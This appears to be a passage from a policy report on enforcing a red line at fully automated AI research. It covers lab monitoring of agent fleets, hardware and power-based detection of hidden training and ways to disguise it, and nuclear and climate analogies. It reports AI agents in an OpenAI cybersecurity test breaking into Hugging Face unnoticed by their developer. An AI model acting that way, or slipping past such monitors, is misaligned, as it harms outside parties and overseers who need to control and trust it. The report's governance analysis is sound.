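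Original research is harder to judge because there is no published answer to compare with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' human authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

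Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and a paper's authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. The models are also older than those Anthropic's staff used in October. But the result fits the pattern in OpenAI's records, where agents build and run experiments while people decide which ones are worth pursuing. It also fits McCandlish's summary of the METR assessment, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

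The evidence points to a real shortage of judgement in mid-2026, but it does not show how long this will last. According to The Indian Express, METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

### A fleet already at work

Hendrycks, quoted by MIRI, gave a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research as an example of a red line. By August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint.

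Some of these agents do routine engineering and most need direction, so they are not equivalent to 30,000 researchers. But their number and the subject of their work now match Hendrycks's example, at least loosely. They fall short of his red line because their work is not fully automated.

Human control of such a fleet is already selective. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and people see about 50 of them. The researchers who assign the work supervise their agents separately, so a government that asked whether people oversee the fleet could truthfully be told yes or no, depending on which kind of oversight it meant.

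The fleet is also hard to separate from the company's other work. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of concerns about its cyber capabilities. In the work OpenAI analysed, researchers allocated 59% less computing power to Astra-class models over the following week. They allocated 17% more to other models, which made up for about 85% of the loss. Limiting one model did little to reduce total training and experimentation because researchers had other uses for the chips.

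The companies could automate much of their research under their stated plans without crossing the line. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it will work under human supervision. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which people still set the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the higher figure, each person would direct as much work as 1,000 people do today. Under the definition in *Superintelligence Strategy*, this scenario would still be AI-assisted research.

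### Removing the last human decisions

Whether full automation would be a distinct event depends on what work people still do. Some of that work makes up for the AI's shortcomings, such as when a researcher notices that an agent has misread a result. The need for this should decline gradually. OpenAI might find that people intervene in half of the longer tasks one year, a fifth the next and a twentieth the year after, and no particular intervention would mark the end of human research. The change would also happen task by task. Epoch AI deliberately split up jobs whose parts AI might automate at very different times, which is one reason its list is so long.

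People also have the authority to approve or refuse. A company can remove that authority on a particular day by changing a policy or its software permissions. Defenders of the red line can fairly call this an event if a rival could learn of it. Removing that authority could also have a large effect, because the last few percent of human work may slow down everything else.

A company might not need to remove every human approval to get most of the speedup. Suppose a project has ten stages, and each takes AI one hour to complete and a person eight hours to approve. The project takes 90 hours. If the person approves only the final result, it takes 18 hours, and if nobody approves anything, it takes 10. Cutting the first nine approvals therefore makes the project five times as fast, while also cutting the last one makes it less than twice as fast again.

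The nine cuts would look like ordinary management decisions. A team might stop reviewing small code changes, then cheap experiments, then anything below a certain budget, each time because the AI's recommendations had proved reliable. The remaining approval would still matter if the person often refused, but would protect very little if refusals became rare. A developer that wanted to stay on the permitted side of the line could keep that one approval indefinitely, spending eight hours per project on it.

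## Detection studies: what a rival state can see

A developer that kept one human approval step in its research would look almost the same from abroad as one that had removed it, because both would run the same chips in the same buildings on much the same work. To enforce a red line at full automation, a rival state would need to know how much computing capacity the developer has, what the chips are doing, and how far people still direct the research. Capacity is the easiest of these to observe, but the red line depends on the last.

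### Physical capacity

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks them using satellite images, permits and other public material. Its September 2026 ranking of the largest AI data centres put xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. Hendrycks and Khoja write that frontier AI data centres are too big and give off too much heat for developers to put them underground easily.

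A site's power supply gives a rough idea of its computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 946 megawatts would run roughly 730,000 of them. But they report that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, so chips two years newer would do about two and a half times as much computing on the same power. An observer who knows only the power supply could therefore be badly wrong about the capacity.

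Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. There must be more now, but an intelligence agency could still follow the biggest ones individually.

A state can know where a rival's data centres are without knowing what they are for. Jason Ross Arnold, in his essay for AI Frontiers, imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. The analysts would have counted the chips correctly but mistaken economic AI for a bid for superintelligence.

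### Arnold's four problems

Arnold's essay, published in August 2025, sets out four problems with the observation that MAIM requires:

1. Chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable proxies for progress, because better algorithms, model designs or uses of data can matter as much.
2. Progress may come in spurts that are over before a rival has understood them.
3. Many laboratories, often with several sites each, are developing advanced AI. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States alone.
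4. Spying on a rival's project can itself escalate the conflict, since the same intelligence could help the spying state catch up.

Arnold's example of the problem with proxies is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent much less on it, and needed much less infrastructure, than American companies did for their leading models, and it partly credited better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets. Arnold quotes *The Cipher Brief*, a national security publication, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The publication inferred that American intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research on the company.

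If that inference is right, the agencies may have had enough access but failed to follow up on what they had. More analysts reading about Chinese algorithms might have helped, but more satellite images would not have helped much. DeepSeek was also catching up cheaply, which is different from pulling far ahead. Even so, a government that relied on counting chips would have underestimated it, and could make the same mistake about a laboratory whose AI systems had found much better algorithms.

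Speed is less of a problem if a recursion takes months, which seems more likely than weeks. Dispersal would matter most if advanced AI no longer needed large concentrations of chips. For now, a state seeking sole control of superintelligence would probably want as many chips as it could get, and its largest sites would stand out.

But spying could cause trouble even if it worked perfectly. A government that discovered foreign agents in its leading laboratory could not easily tell whether they had come to check on a red line or to steal the model. Arnold also expects governments to put out false information that understates their progress, so a reassuring report from inside a rival's project might provide little assurance. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation.

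### Telling training from serving customers

Knowing what the chips are doing would help a rival state judge their purpose. AI chips mostly do one of two jobs, training or inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its performance, while inference runs a finished model to produce output, such as answers for customers. Training involves extra steps that inference doesn't, so the two jobs use power differently.

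Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and built a classifier to detect training. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Its accuracy was between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises, which were not in its training data.

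These readings come from the operator's own machines, so an inspector would need hardware that prevents tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a sensor, which the inspector would own, around the power cables of a single chip. From five-second recordings, they could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models the classifier had not been trained on. They haven't established whether the method works on other kinds of chip.

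Putting a sensor on every chip in a big data centre would be a huge job. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter on a facility's power supply would be enough to detect training. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and power use dips during each pause. A tracker that followed this rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

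That result comes from simulated data, because measurements from real facilities are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues also had to write their own model of inference power, which they haven't checked against real recordings. And the meter detects a regular rhythm, which isn't unique to training. A company that processes a large batch of documents overnight might produce a similar one.

Small error rates also add up. A meter that checks for training every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that never trained anything. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by accumulating evidence over time. When they simulated 2,000 days of inference, their combined test raised only three false alarms.

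Another approach is to ask the operator what its chips are doing and check the answer. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current a chip drew during permitted work, then used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training mixed in with inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is far too few to establish a rate, and inspectors could look for alarms that occur on many chips at once, but the method isn't ready for a large data centre.

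Kimpson tested one chip and a very small model. The method also depends on complete reference recordings. When they left out the chip's idle state, the monitor signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

All these methods need either something attached to the chip, its power supply or the building, or trustworthy readings from inside. They are tools for inspectors whom the operator has let in, and a foreign government with only satellite images can't use them.

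### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful. The model learns from its own attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and generating them is inference. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical lessons from this kind of training, rollouts take up most of the running time.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning jobs configured with up to 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for inference. If one job used both maximums, about 82% of its chips would be running inference, and an inspector who examined chips at random would mostly see what looked like a system serving customers.

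The two kinds of inference are also starting to share hardware. *ROSE* (2026) describes organizations with separate groups of chips for serving customers and for rollouts, and proposes lending the chips that serve customers to training when those chips are idle. The same chips could then serve customers in the afternoon and help train the next model at night.

Serving customers still differs in some ways from generating rollouts for training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that customers send requests when they like, while a developer decides when rollouts start and often repeats the same tasks. The model that serves customers usually stays fixed for a long time, but the one that generates rollouts keeps changing during training. An inspector who could see when work arrived, or how often the model was updated, might be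 able to tell the two uses apart.

Nobody seems to have tested this. The only training Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model a little further, and Rahman and Tajdari don't include reinforcement learning in their list of types of ordinary training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a facility where a single training run accounts for 90% of peak power. In the Beam example, the training chips would make up less than a fifth of the total, so the rhythm might be much fainter.

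*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning requires fewer updates between devices than other training, so it is better suited to being spread across several sites. This strengthens Arnold's point about dispersal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

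### Whether people still direct the research

Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference would not show whether a company had crossed the red line. An AI agent that writes code for an experiment is doing inference whether a researcher or another AI gave it the task, and the experiment may be a training run in either case. An observer would have to look for evidence of automation in how the company works.

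*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of automation and its effects, four of which relate directly to what an outsider might look for. Secrecy and the pace of releases are two other possible signs.

| Possible trace | What full automation might do to it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal share of computing | Raise it, as the company runs more AI agents for itself | The company; outsiders could make rough estimates |
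| Number of researchers | Lower it, perhaps only at a late stage | Partly visible in job advertisements and professional profiles |
| Computing's share of research spending | Raise it | The company, and governments that required reports |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Lengthen the list | The company |
| Secrecy | Increase it | Anyone, though the reason would be unclear |
| Pace of releases | Speed it up, or slow it if the best models stay inside | Anyone |

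Staffing levels could mislead a rival state. Chan and colleagues point out that human work may become more valuable just before full automation, because people are needed for the few tasks AI can't yet do. A laboratory might keep hiring until AI could do the last of those tasks. A rival that waited for the number of researchers to fall would then notice only after recursive self-improvement had begun.

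The list of permissions would be the best evidence, because it records which decisions still need a person's approval and would change when the company removed the last of these requirements. But the list is internal, and even a complete copy would not show whether the people on it examined what they approved.

Secrecy alone is weak evidence of a bid for superintelligence because it has many innocent explanations. Companies hide their methods from competitors, as Anthropic did with its redactions to METR's assessment. A sudden increase in secrecy might justify a closer look, but it could just as easily be a response to a theft.

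Chan and colleagues proposed their measures but did not test whether an outsider could use any of them as a warning. The pace of releases has come closest to being tested. The result was discouraging, because part of METR's evidence that Anthropic was speeding up came from unreleased models, which an outsider tracking releases would miss.

Researchers can't yet properly test whether a classifier would detect a recursion. They can record thousands of training runs and check how many it catches, but no laboratory is known to have fully automated its research, so there is no example of a recursion to check against. Anthropic and OpenAI also haven't settled how much automation is too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither has proposed levels at which its published measures would trigger limits.

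### How often an alarm would be right

Any warning system for recursion would make mistakes, and recursions are presumably rare. As a worked example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has a recursion under way. The system detects 80% of recursions and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where there is none. In 1,000 such situations, the results would be:

| | Recursion under way | No recursion |
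|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct. A government that attacked at every alarm would therefore hit a project with no recursion in about seven cases out of ten. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only about 1% of the cases without one involve a recursion.

Better sensors would help. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured for detecting ordinary training, an alarm would be right about 63% of the time. But training is much easier to define than the absence of human direction, and nobody has shown that a recursion detector could do as well.

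How often an alarm is right also depends on the starting estimate. If the chance of a recursion is 1% instead of 5%, an alarm in the original example is right only about 7% of the time. Two governments with the same sensors could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm if one was more suspicious to begin with.

A second alarm would raise the 30% to about 77%, but only if the two systems' errors were independent. A company that moves thousands of chips to a new product and tells its staff not to talk about it could set off both a power-use alarm and a secrecy alarm. Together, the two would be little stronger evidence than either alone.

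A weak alarm might still lead to an attack. Suppose sabotage reliably stopped a recursion, and a government thought that missing one would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as attacking an innocent project. Attacking would then minimize its expected loss even if the alarm had only a 30% chance of being right. Arnold describes the harm from missing a recursion as existential, which would put the ratio far above 2.4. Poor visibility could therefore lead to too many attacks, rather than the passivity that critics of the red line expect.

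Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger. They also claim that MAIM makes the race more stable, but that depends partly on whether states can improve their information before they have to act on it. In the meantime, for a 30% alarm, a response that does little damage, such as demanding an explanation, is much more appropriate than a missile strike.

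### Threats and inspections

Inspections could provide better information, but a state would have to persuade its rival to allow them. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. David Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, calls this circular, because a state that can't monitor the red line without inspections can't aim its threats well enough to get its rival to accept them.

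Abecassis sees one possible solution, which is to threaten assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, including some unrelated to AI. The threatening state would then not need to know which project had crossed the line. But he considers this unprecedented, and governments have good reasons to resist blackmail. Any access won this way would also need very careful checking, because the other side would have granted it unwillingly.

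Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can begin without inspections, because states already spy on each other and could start with what they learn that way. As the risk of sabotage grew, both sides would come to prefer being able to see each other's projects to an all-out race without that knowledge. They call deterrence an "organic pathway" to cooperation and argue that governments won't hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason.

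This breaks the circle if crude information is enough for the first demand. A state could ask to inspect every site above a certain size and treat refusal as a warning sign. It would not need to detect a recursion first, because it can see the site and knows whether the rival has refused. Nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent of sorts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that states in that field can presume that a party which won't cooperate is breaking the rules.

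The presumption would be weaker for AI, because a company has commercial reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from its models even if it isn't violating an arms-control agreement. Many sites above a given size would also serve ordinary customers, so demanding inspections there would affect the economic AI that the strategy is meant to leave alone.

An incentive to allow inspections is also not the same as a working method. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on AI:

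- security features inside the chips
- devices that check the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They concluded in July 2025 that states could eventually be confident in such a system, but that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". By late 2026, researchers had tested power sensors on real chips, with promising results. A meter that covers a whole facility had been tested only in simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues were planning a study with real equipment, which they did not yet have.

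The technical methods would mostly confirm what computing a site had done. Staff would know whether people still directed the research, so interviews and whistleblowers may be better suited to this red line. Baker and colleagues consider both relatively simple and ready to use, though they are unsure how effective either would be. Interviews would need the rival's agreement but national intelligence might not, so intelligence is the most likely starting point for the process that Hendrycks and Khoja describe.

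The better detection tools need the operator's cooperation. Kimpson's method, for example, requires an inspector to have temporary access to the operator's hardware to record what permitted work looks like. If a state gained that access through early threats and rough intelligence, the method could improve the information behind later decisions, but it can't provide the information a state needs to make the first threat.

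### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

A developer may not know what its own AI systems are doing. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

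OpenAI had records and access that no foreign government would have, and it still needed that week. This is a reason to doubt any arrangement that relies on developers to report promptly when their systems cross a line. Inspectors who depended on the company's account could not have found out before the company did.

A foreign rival could notice the effects of an AI project before the developer had worked out their cause. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it, because the attack had a victim outside the laboratory.

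A recursion might have no such victim. Its agents could spend months designing a new model without touching anyone else's computers, and their work would look much like the company's existing research. But a recursion would be far larger and longer than a three-day attack, and the developer would probably have started it deliberately. If the recursion lasted for months, a week's delay would matter little, provided that somebody outside eventually found out.

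## Cases and exercises: whether rivals act against gradual advances

A government that learns of a rival's advance still has to decide whether to act. No state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI project to prevent superintelligence. The closest evidence comes from nuclear programmes, where civilian and weapons work also share most of their steps.

### How much of the work toward a bomb is civilian

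Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on, according to MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001). Enrichment raises that percentage. Today's power reactors work best at around 5%, and some advanced designs at close to 20%, according to Belfer Center's *The Iran War*. A nuclear explosive also becomes theoretically possible at about 20%, though hardly practical, and weapons designers generally want about 90%.

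Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes as the amount of effort needed to reach a given level. The calculation uses a value function, which Grasso (2007), in *Nuclear Fuel Enrichment Basilar Concepts*, defines as

V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x) / x)

where x is the fraction of uranium-235. To find the work, multiply the mass of each material by its value, add the results for the product and the waste, and subtract the result for the uranium that went in.

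Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 takes about 193 separative work units and 218 kg of natural uranium, if the plant's waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. The table shows the lower grades the uranium passes through, assuming that the later stages return their waste at the natural concentration and that the whole process would take the plant a year.

| Grade | Typical use | Material left | Work done | Time to 90% |
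|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Limit in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran | 30 kg | 73% | 99 days |
| 5% | Most power reactors | 21 kg | 78% | 82 days |
| 20% | Some advanced reactors | 4.6 kg | 92% | 29 days |
| 60% | Few civilian uses | 1.5 kg | 98% | 8 days |
| 90% | Weapons | 1 kg | 100% | – |

Most of the work comes early because the plant has the most material to process then. A country that stockpiles ordinary reactor fuel has done more than three-quarters of the enrichment needed for a weapon, and it has an innocent explanation for all of it. The times are optimistic, since a real plant would have to rearrange its machines, and the country would still have to build a working bomb.

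A rival that waited for 90% enrichment would have almost no time left to act. A red line at fully automated AI research could also come late, because a laboratory might already be working many times as fast as before while people still did the last few percent of the work. A government can at least calculate how much time is left in the case of uranium.

### China, 1960–64

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, American intelligence already knew that China was working towards a nuclear bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations responded.

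One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. His administration used spy planes and satellites to monitor the Chinese programme, and he wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the facilities. In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied how to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) summarizes their options, which ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on weapons facilities.

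In October 1963, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished the first detailed study of what a Chinese bomb would change. He concluded that it would not alter the balance of military power in Asia for the indefinite future, because American forces could strike China and China could not strike the United States. He expected Chinese leaders to stay cautious and to want the bomb mainly to deter attacks on their own territory.

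In April 1964, he completed a second study, on whether to attack. It considered an American air raid, an air raid by Taiwan, sabotage by agents already in China, and a parachute drop of Taiwanese saboteurs. A team of 100 saboteurs could do great damage but could not completely destroy a facility. Johnson saw some benefits in an attack, such as giving India less reason to build a bomb of its own, but he had four objections:

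- The United States might not know where all the targets were.
- An attack would buy perhaps four or five years. China would then rebuild, probably underground and with better air defences.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.
- An unprovoked attack would be politically costly around the world.

On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that letting China test a nuclear bomb would be better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". Johnson agreed the same day. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, then sounded out the Soviet ambassador about cooperating against China, but this failed, as earlier American approaches had. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

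The boiling-frog effect can't explain this restraint. American officials expected the test and told the press about it more than two weeks in advance, partly to soften its political impact. Salami slicing doesn't explain it well either, because a nuclear explosion is a single, very distinct event. The officials judged that attacking would be worse than living with the result. Burr and Richelson also point to the coming election and to President Johnson's determination to avoid a war with China.

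The intelligence was poor because analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first bombs had. This mistake had little to do with gradual change. They also thought China's uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, but it had been producing suitable uranium since January 1964. In August, satellite photographs showed a tower at the test site, but the analysts still expected no test before the end of the year because they thought China lacked the plutonium. On 15 October, the CIA's scientists predicted a test within six to eight months, and China tested the bomb the next day. A government that judges a rival's AI progress by counting its chips could be misled in the same way.

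The documents also contain an argument against the open threats that MAIM depends on. In early September 1964, Assistant Secretary of State William Bundy, McGeorge's brother, suggested that the secretary of state hint at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil an attack, stir up fears of war and give Beijing a justification for its bomb.

The case is weaker evidence about superintelligence than it first appears. Robert Johnson could recommend restraint because one Chinese bomb was a small change compared with overwhelming American superiority. MAIM's proponents expect sole control of superintelligence to be a much bigger change, which would justify much bigger risks. But a government would have to believe this in advance, and the US government set aside Kennedy's alarm after two careful studies by a planner who thought the threat was exaggerated.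 The effects of superintelligence are much harder to predict than those of a bomb, so officials who want to avoid a confrontation can probably make a respectable case for waiting.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea built its bomb over a longer period, with many interruptions. In 1994, the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, which could supply plutonium, but instead reached an agreement that froze the reactor's operation. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled international inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, said in 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and tested one in October 2006.

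Some of this, such as the accumulation of plutonium, was gradual. But North Korea expelled inspectors and left a treaty publicly, on known dates, and other states responded with talks and sanctions rather than force. North Korea could have answered an attack by shelling Seoul, which is within range of its artillery, and a clearer red line would not have removed that danger.

Iran is the best evidence that a rival will use force against a gradual advance, because Israel and the United States attacked it before it had a bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium only to 3.67%. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran passed the limit in 2019, then reached 20% and 60% in 2021. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies told Congress they did not think Iran was building a weapon. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites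 on 22 June.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attack began. By the calculation above, further enrichment could have turned this into roughly 290 kg of 90% uranium, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure, and only 2% of the enrichment work remained. Two governments acted because of what Iran had accumulated, although it had not tested a bomb or, as far as inspectors knew, produced a stock of weapons-grade uranium.

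Hendrycks and Khoja, writing three months later, compared MAIM to the American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports their claim that states can act without a precise red line. It gives less support to deterrence, because Iran had faced the threat of attack for years and enriched uranium to 60% anyway. They quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND, who doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined state, since giving up a programme would leave it about as badly off as losing the programme to an attack. The threat may still have discouraged Iran from taking the last step to 90%.

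Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to David Abecassis's essay for MIRI. Iran later enriched far more uranium than before. The open bombing in 2025 did much more damage than this sabotage, but it left other governments knowing less about Iran's most dangerous material. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and the agency could no longer verify the location of Iran's 60% enriched uranium. UN sanctions returned in September.

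The danger of attacking seems to explain these three outcomes better than the size of each step. China and North Korea could retaliate in ways that the United States was unwilling to risk. By June 2025, Israel had badly weakened Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah, which made an attack on Iran less dangerous than it would have been a few years earlier. Israel had also bombed unfinished or newly built reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, when neither country could do much in return. These few cases can't prove a rule, but if the pattern holds for AI, an open attack between the United States and China is unlikely even with a clear red line, because both have nuclear weapons.

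### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Uranium enrichment is measured on an agreed scale, so even rival governments that distrust each other will agree on what 60% means and how much work remains to reach weapons grade. AI has no equivalent scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index can rank models, but nobody knows what score a model would need to start a self-sustaining acceleration, or how far that is from superintelligence. A rival could accept every published measurement and still not know whether it had days or years left.

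The Iranian case also relied on inspectors. For much of the time before the attack, the IAEA took samples, weighed material and published the results, so other governments argued mostly about Iran's intentions rather than its stockpile. By contrast, the most detailed outside assessment of AI research so far, METR's work at Anthropic, depended on the company's invitation, and readers could not see most of the evidence behind it.

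The civilian markets for uranium and AI also differ. Power companies have no use for uranium enriched to 90%, so a state that makes it isn't serving ordinary commercial demand. AI customers generally want the most capable model they can afford, so there may be no level of capability at which the commercial explanation stops being plausible. That would make the AI case harder for a rival than the nuclear one.

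The AI case may be easier than the nuclear one in one respect. Uranium enriched for a reactor stays useful for making a bomb as long as the country keeps it, but a lead in AI may disappear within months if rivals catch up. A government that lets one AI advance pass has therefore not necessarily allowed a permanent change in the balance of power.

### What experiments say about boiling frogs

In the nuclear cases, governments noticed what was happening and argued about what to do. The boiling-frog worry is that rivals might not notice gradual AI progress, or might stop caring about it. The most relevant experiments are about climate change, which people also experience as a slow shift in ordinary conditions.

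*Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) tested whether the form of the information matters. The researchers told 799 people in the United States about a fictional town with cold winters. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. They matched the two kinds of graph in pairs with equally strong trends.

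People who saw the lake data rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. *Perceived impact of climate change* (2025), a summary from the NOMIS Foundation, gives the effect size as 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had seen the lake data would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. This modest difference appeared again in a replication with 440 people, and in an experiment with 247 people that used records from five real lakes, where the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

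In a second experiment, with 398 people, Liu and colleagues looked for the reason by asking participants whether they could see a point at which the pattern had suddenly changed. Among those who saw the lake data, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Neither kind of graph had such a point, because the researchers had generated both with a constant rate of change. People who thought they saw one also rated the effect of climate change higher.

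Their statistical model suggests why this happens. Temperatures vary a lot from year to year, so a small rise can look like ordinary variation. A lake either freezes or doesn't, and when a run of frozen winters is followed by a run of unfrozen ones, a sudden change in the odds of freezing looks like a good explanation. Even a model that applied the rules of probability was more likely to detect sudden changes in the yes-or-no data.

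This finding suggests that an intelligence report on a red line would probably get more attention if it gave a yes-or-no answer to "Does a person still approve each experiment?" than if it gave a rise in automation from 61% to 64%. Liu and colleagues make a similar recommendation for climate change, to define a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions. But their participants saw sudden changes that had not occurred. A leader who read a series of yes-or-no reports could likewise believe that a rival had just broken out when it had only continued a steady trend.

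The study also gives limited support to the idea that people ignore gradual change. Those who saw the temperature graph still gave an average rating of 6.6 out of 10, well above the middle of the scale. They spent about two minutes on the task and saw eighty years of data at once, whereas a government experiences the change one year at a time.

For the observational study *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted how many posts mentioned the weather in each county each week, then compared places with different recent histories of unusual temperatures.

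People posted more about unusual weather, but the effect faded as they got used to it. After more than five straight years of unusual cold at a given time of year, they no longer posted more about it. People seemed to judge what was normal from the weather of two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most. Their mood did not adapt in the same way, as posts on other subjects stayed more negative during the unusual weather even after people had stopped commenting on it more than usual.

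Moore and colleagues applied this shifting baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate under high emissions. The country became much hotter over the century than it was in 1981–2010, but an average year was only slightly warmer than people would have come to expect, and about a quarter of years felt cooler.

If the same baseline applied to AI, steady progress would never become more surprising, even though the danger could keep growing. On an index that rose by 15 points a year, an observer who compared each new model with the average from two to eight years earlier would always find it about 75 points ahead. If progress accelerated, the gap would widen and the change would stand out.

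A more basic reason for caution about the comparison is that climate changes slowly relative to a baseline of two to eight years, while AI changes quickly. In September 2026, that baseline would have covered roughly 2018 to 2024, and the best AI systems were far beyond anything from those years. Taken literally, the Twitter result therefore implies that people would be astonished by AI progress, not complacent about it. People may get used to new technology faster than to new weather, but this study can't show whether they do.

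Unlike members of the public, intelligence services also keep records, compare new reports with old ones, and employ staff to notice slow changes. The errors over China in 1964 came from a mistaken assumption about plutonium, and analysts corrected part of their estimate when they reviewed the evidence. Habituation is probably a greater risk among the leaders who read the reports. Moore and colleagues note that policy tends to advance during short periods of public attention, and a president who has heard every month for three years that AI is improving rapidly may spend little time on the next report.

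### Exercises that play out an AI race

In tabletop exercises, people play the part of those leaders. Abecassis's MIRI essay describes two, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act out a race between the United States and China. In the games he had seen, the two sides commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects, which slowed both but stopped neither, and the situation was fairly stable. By April 2025, he had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development.

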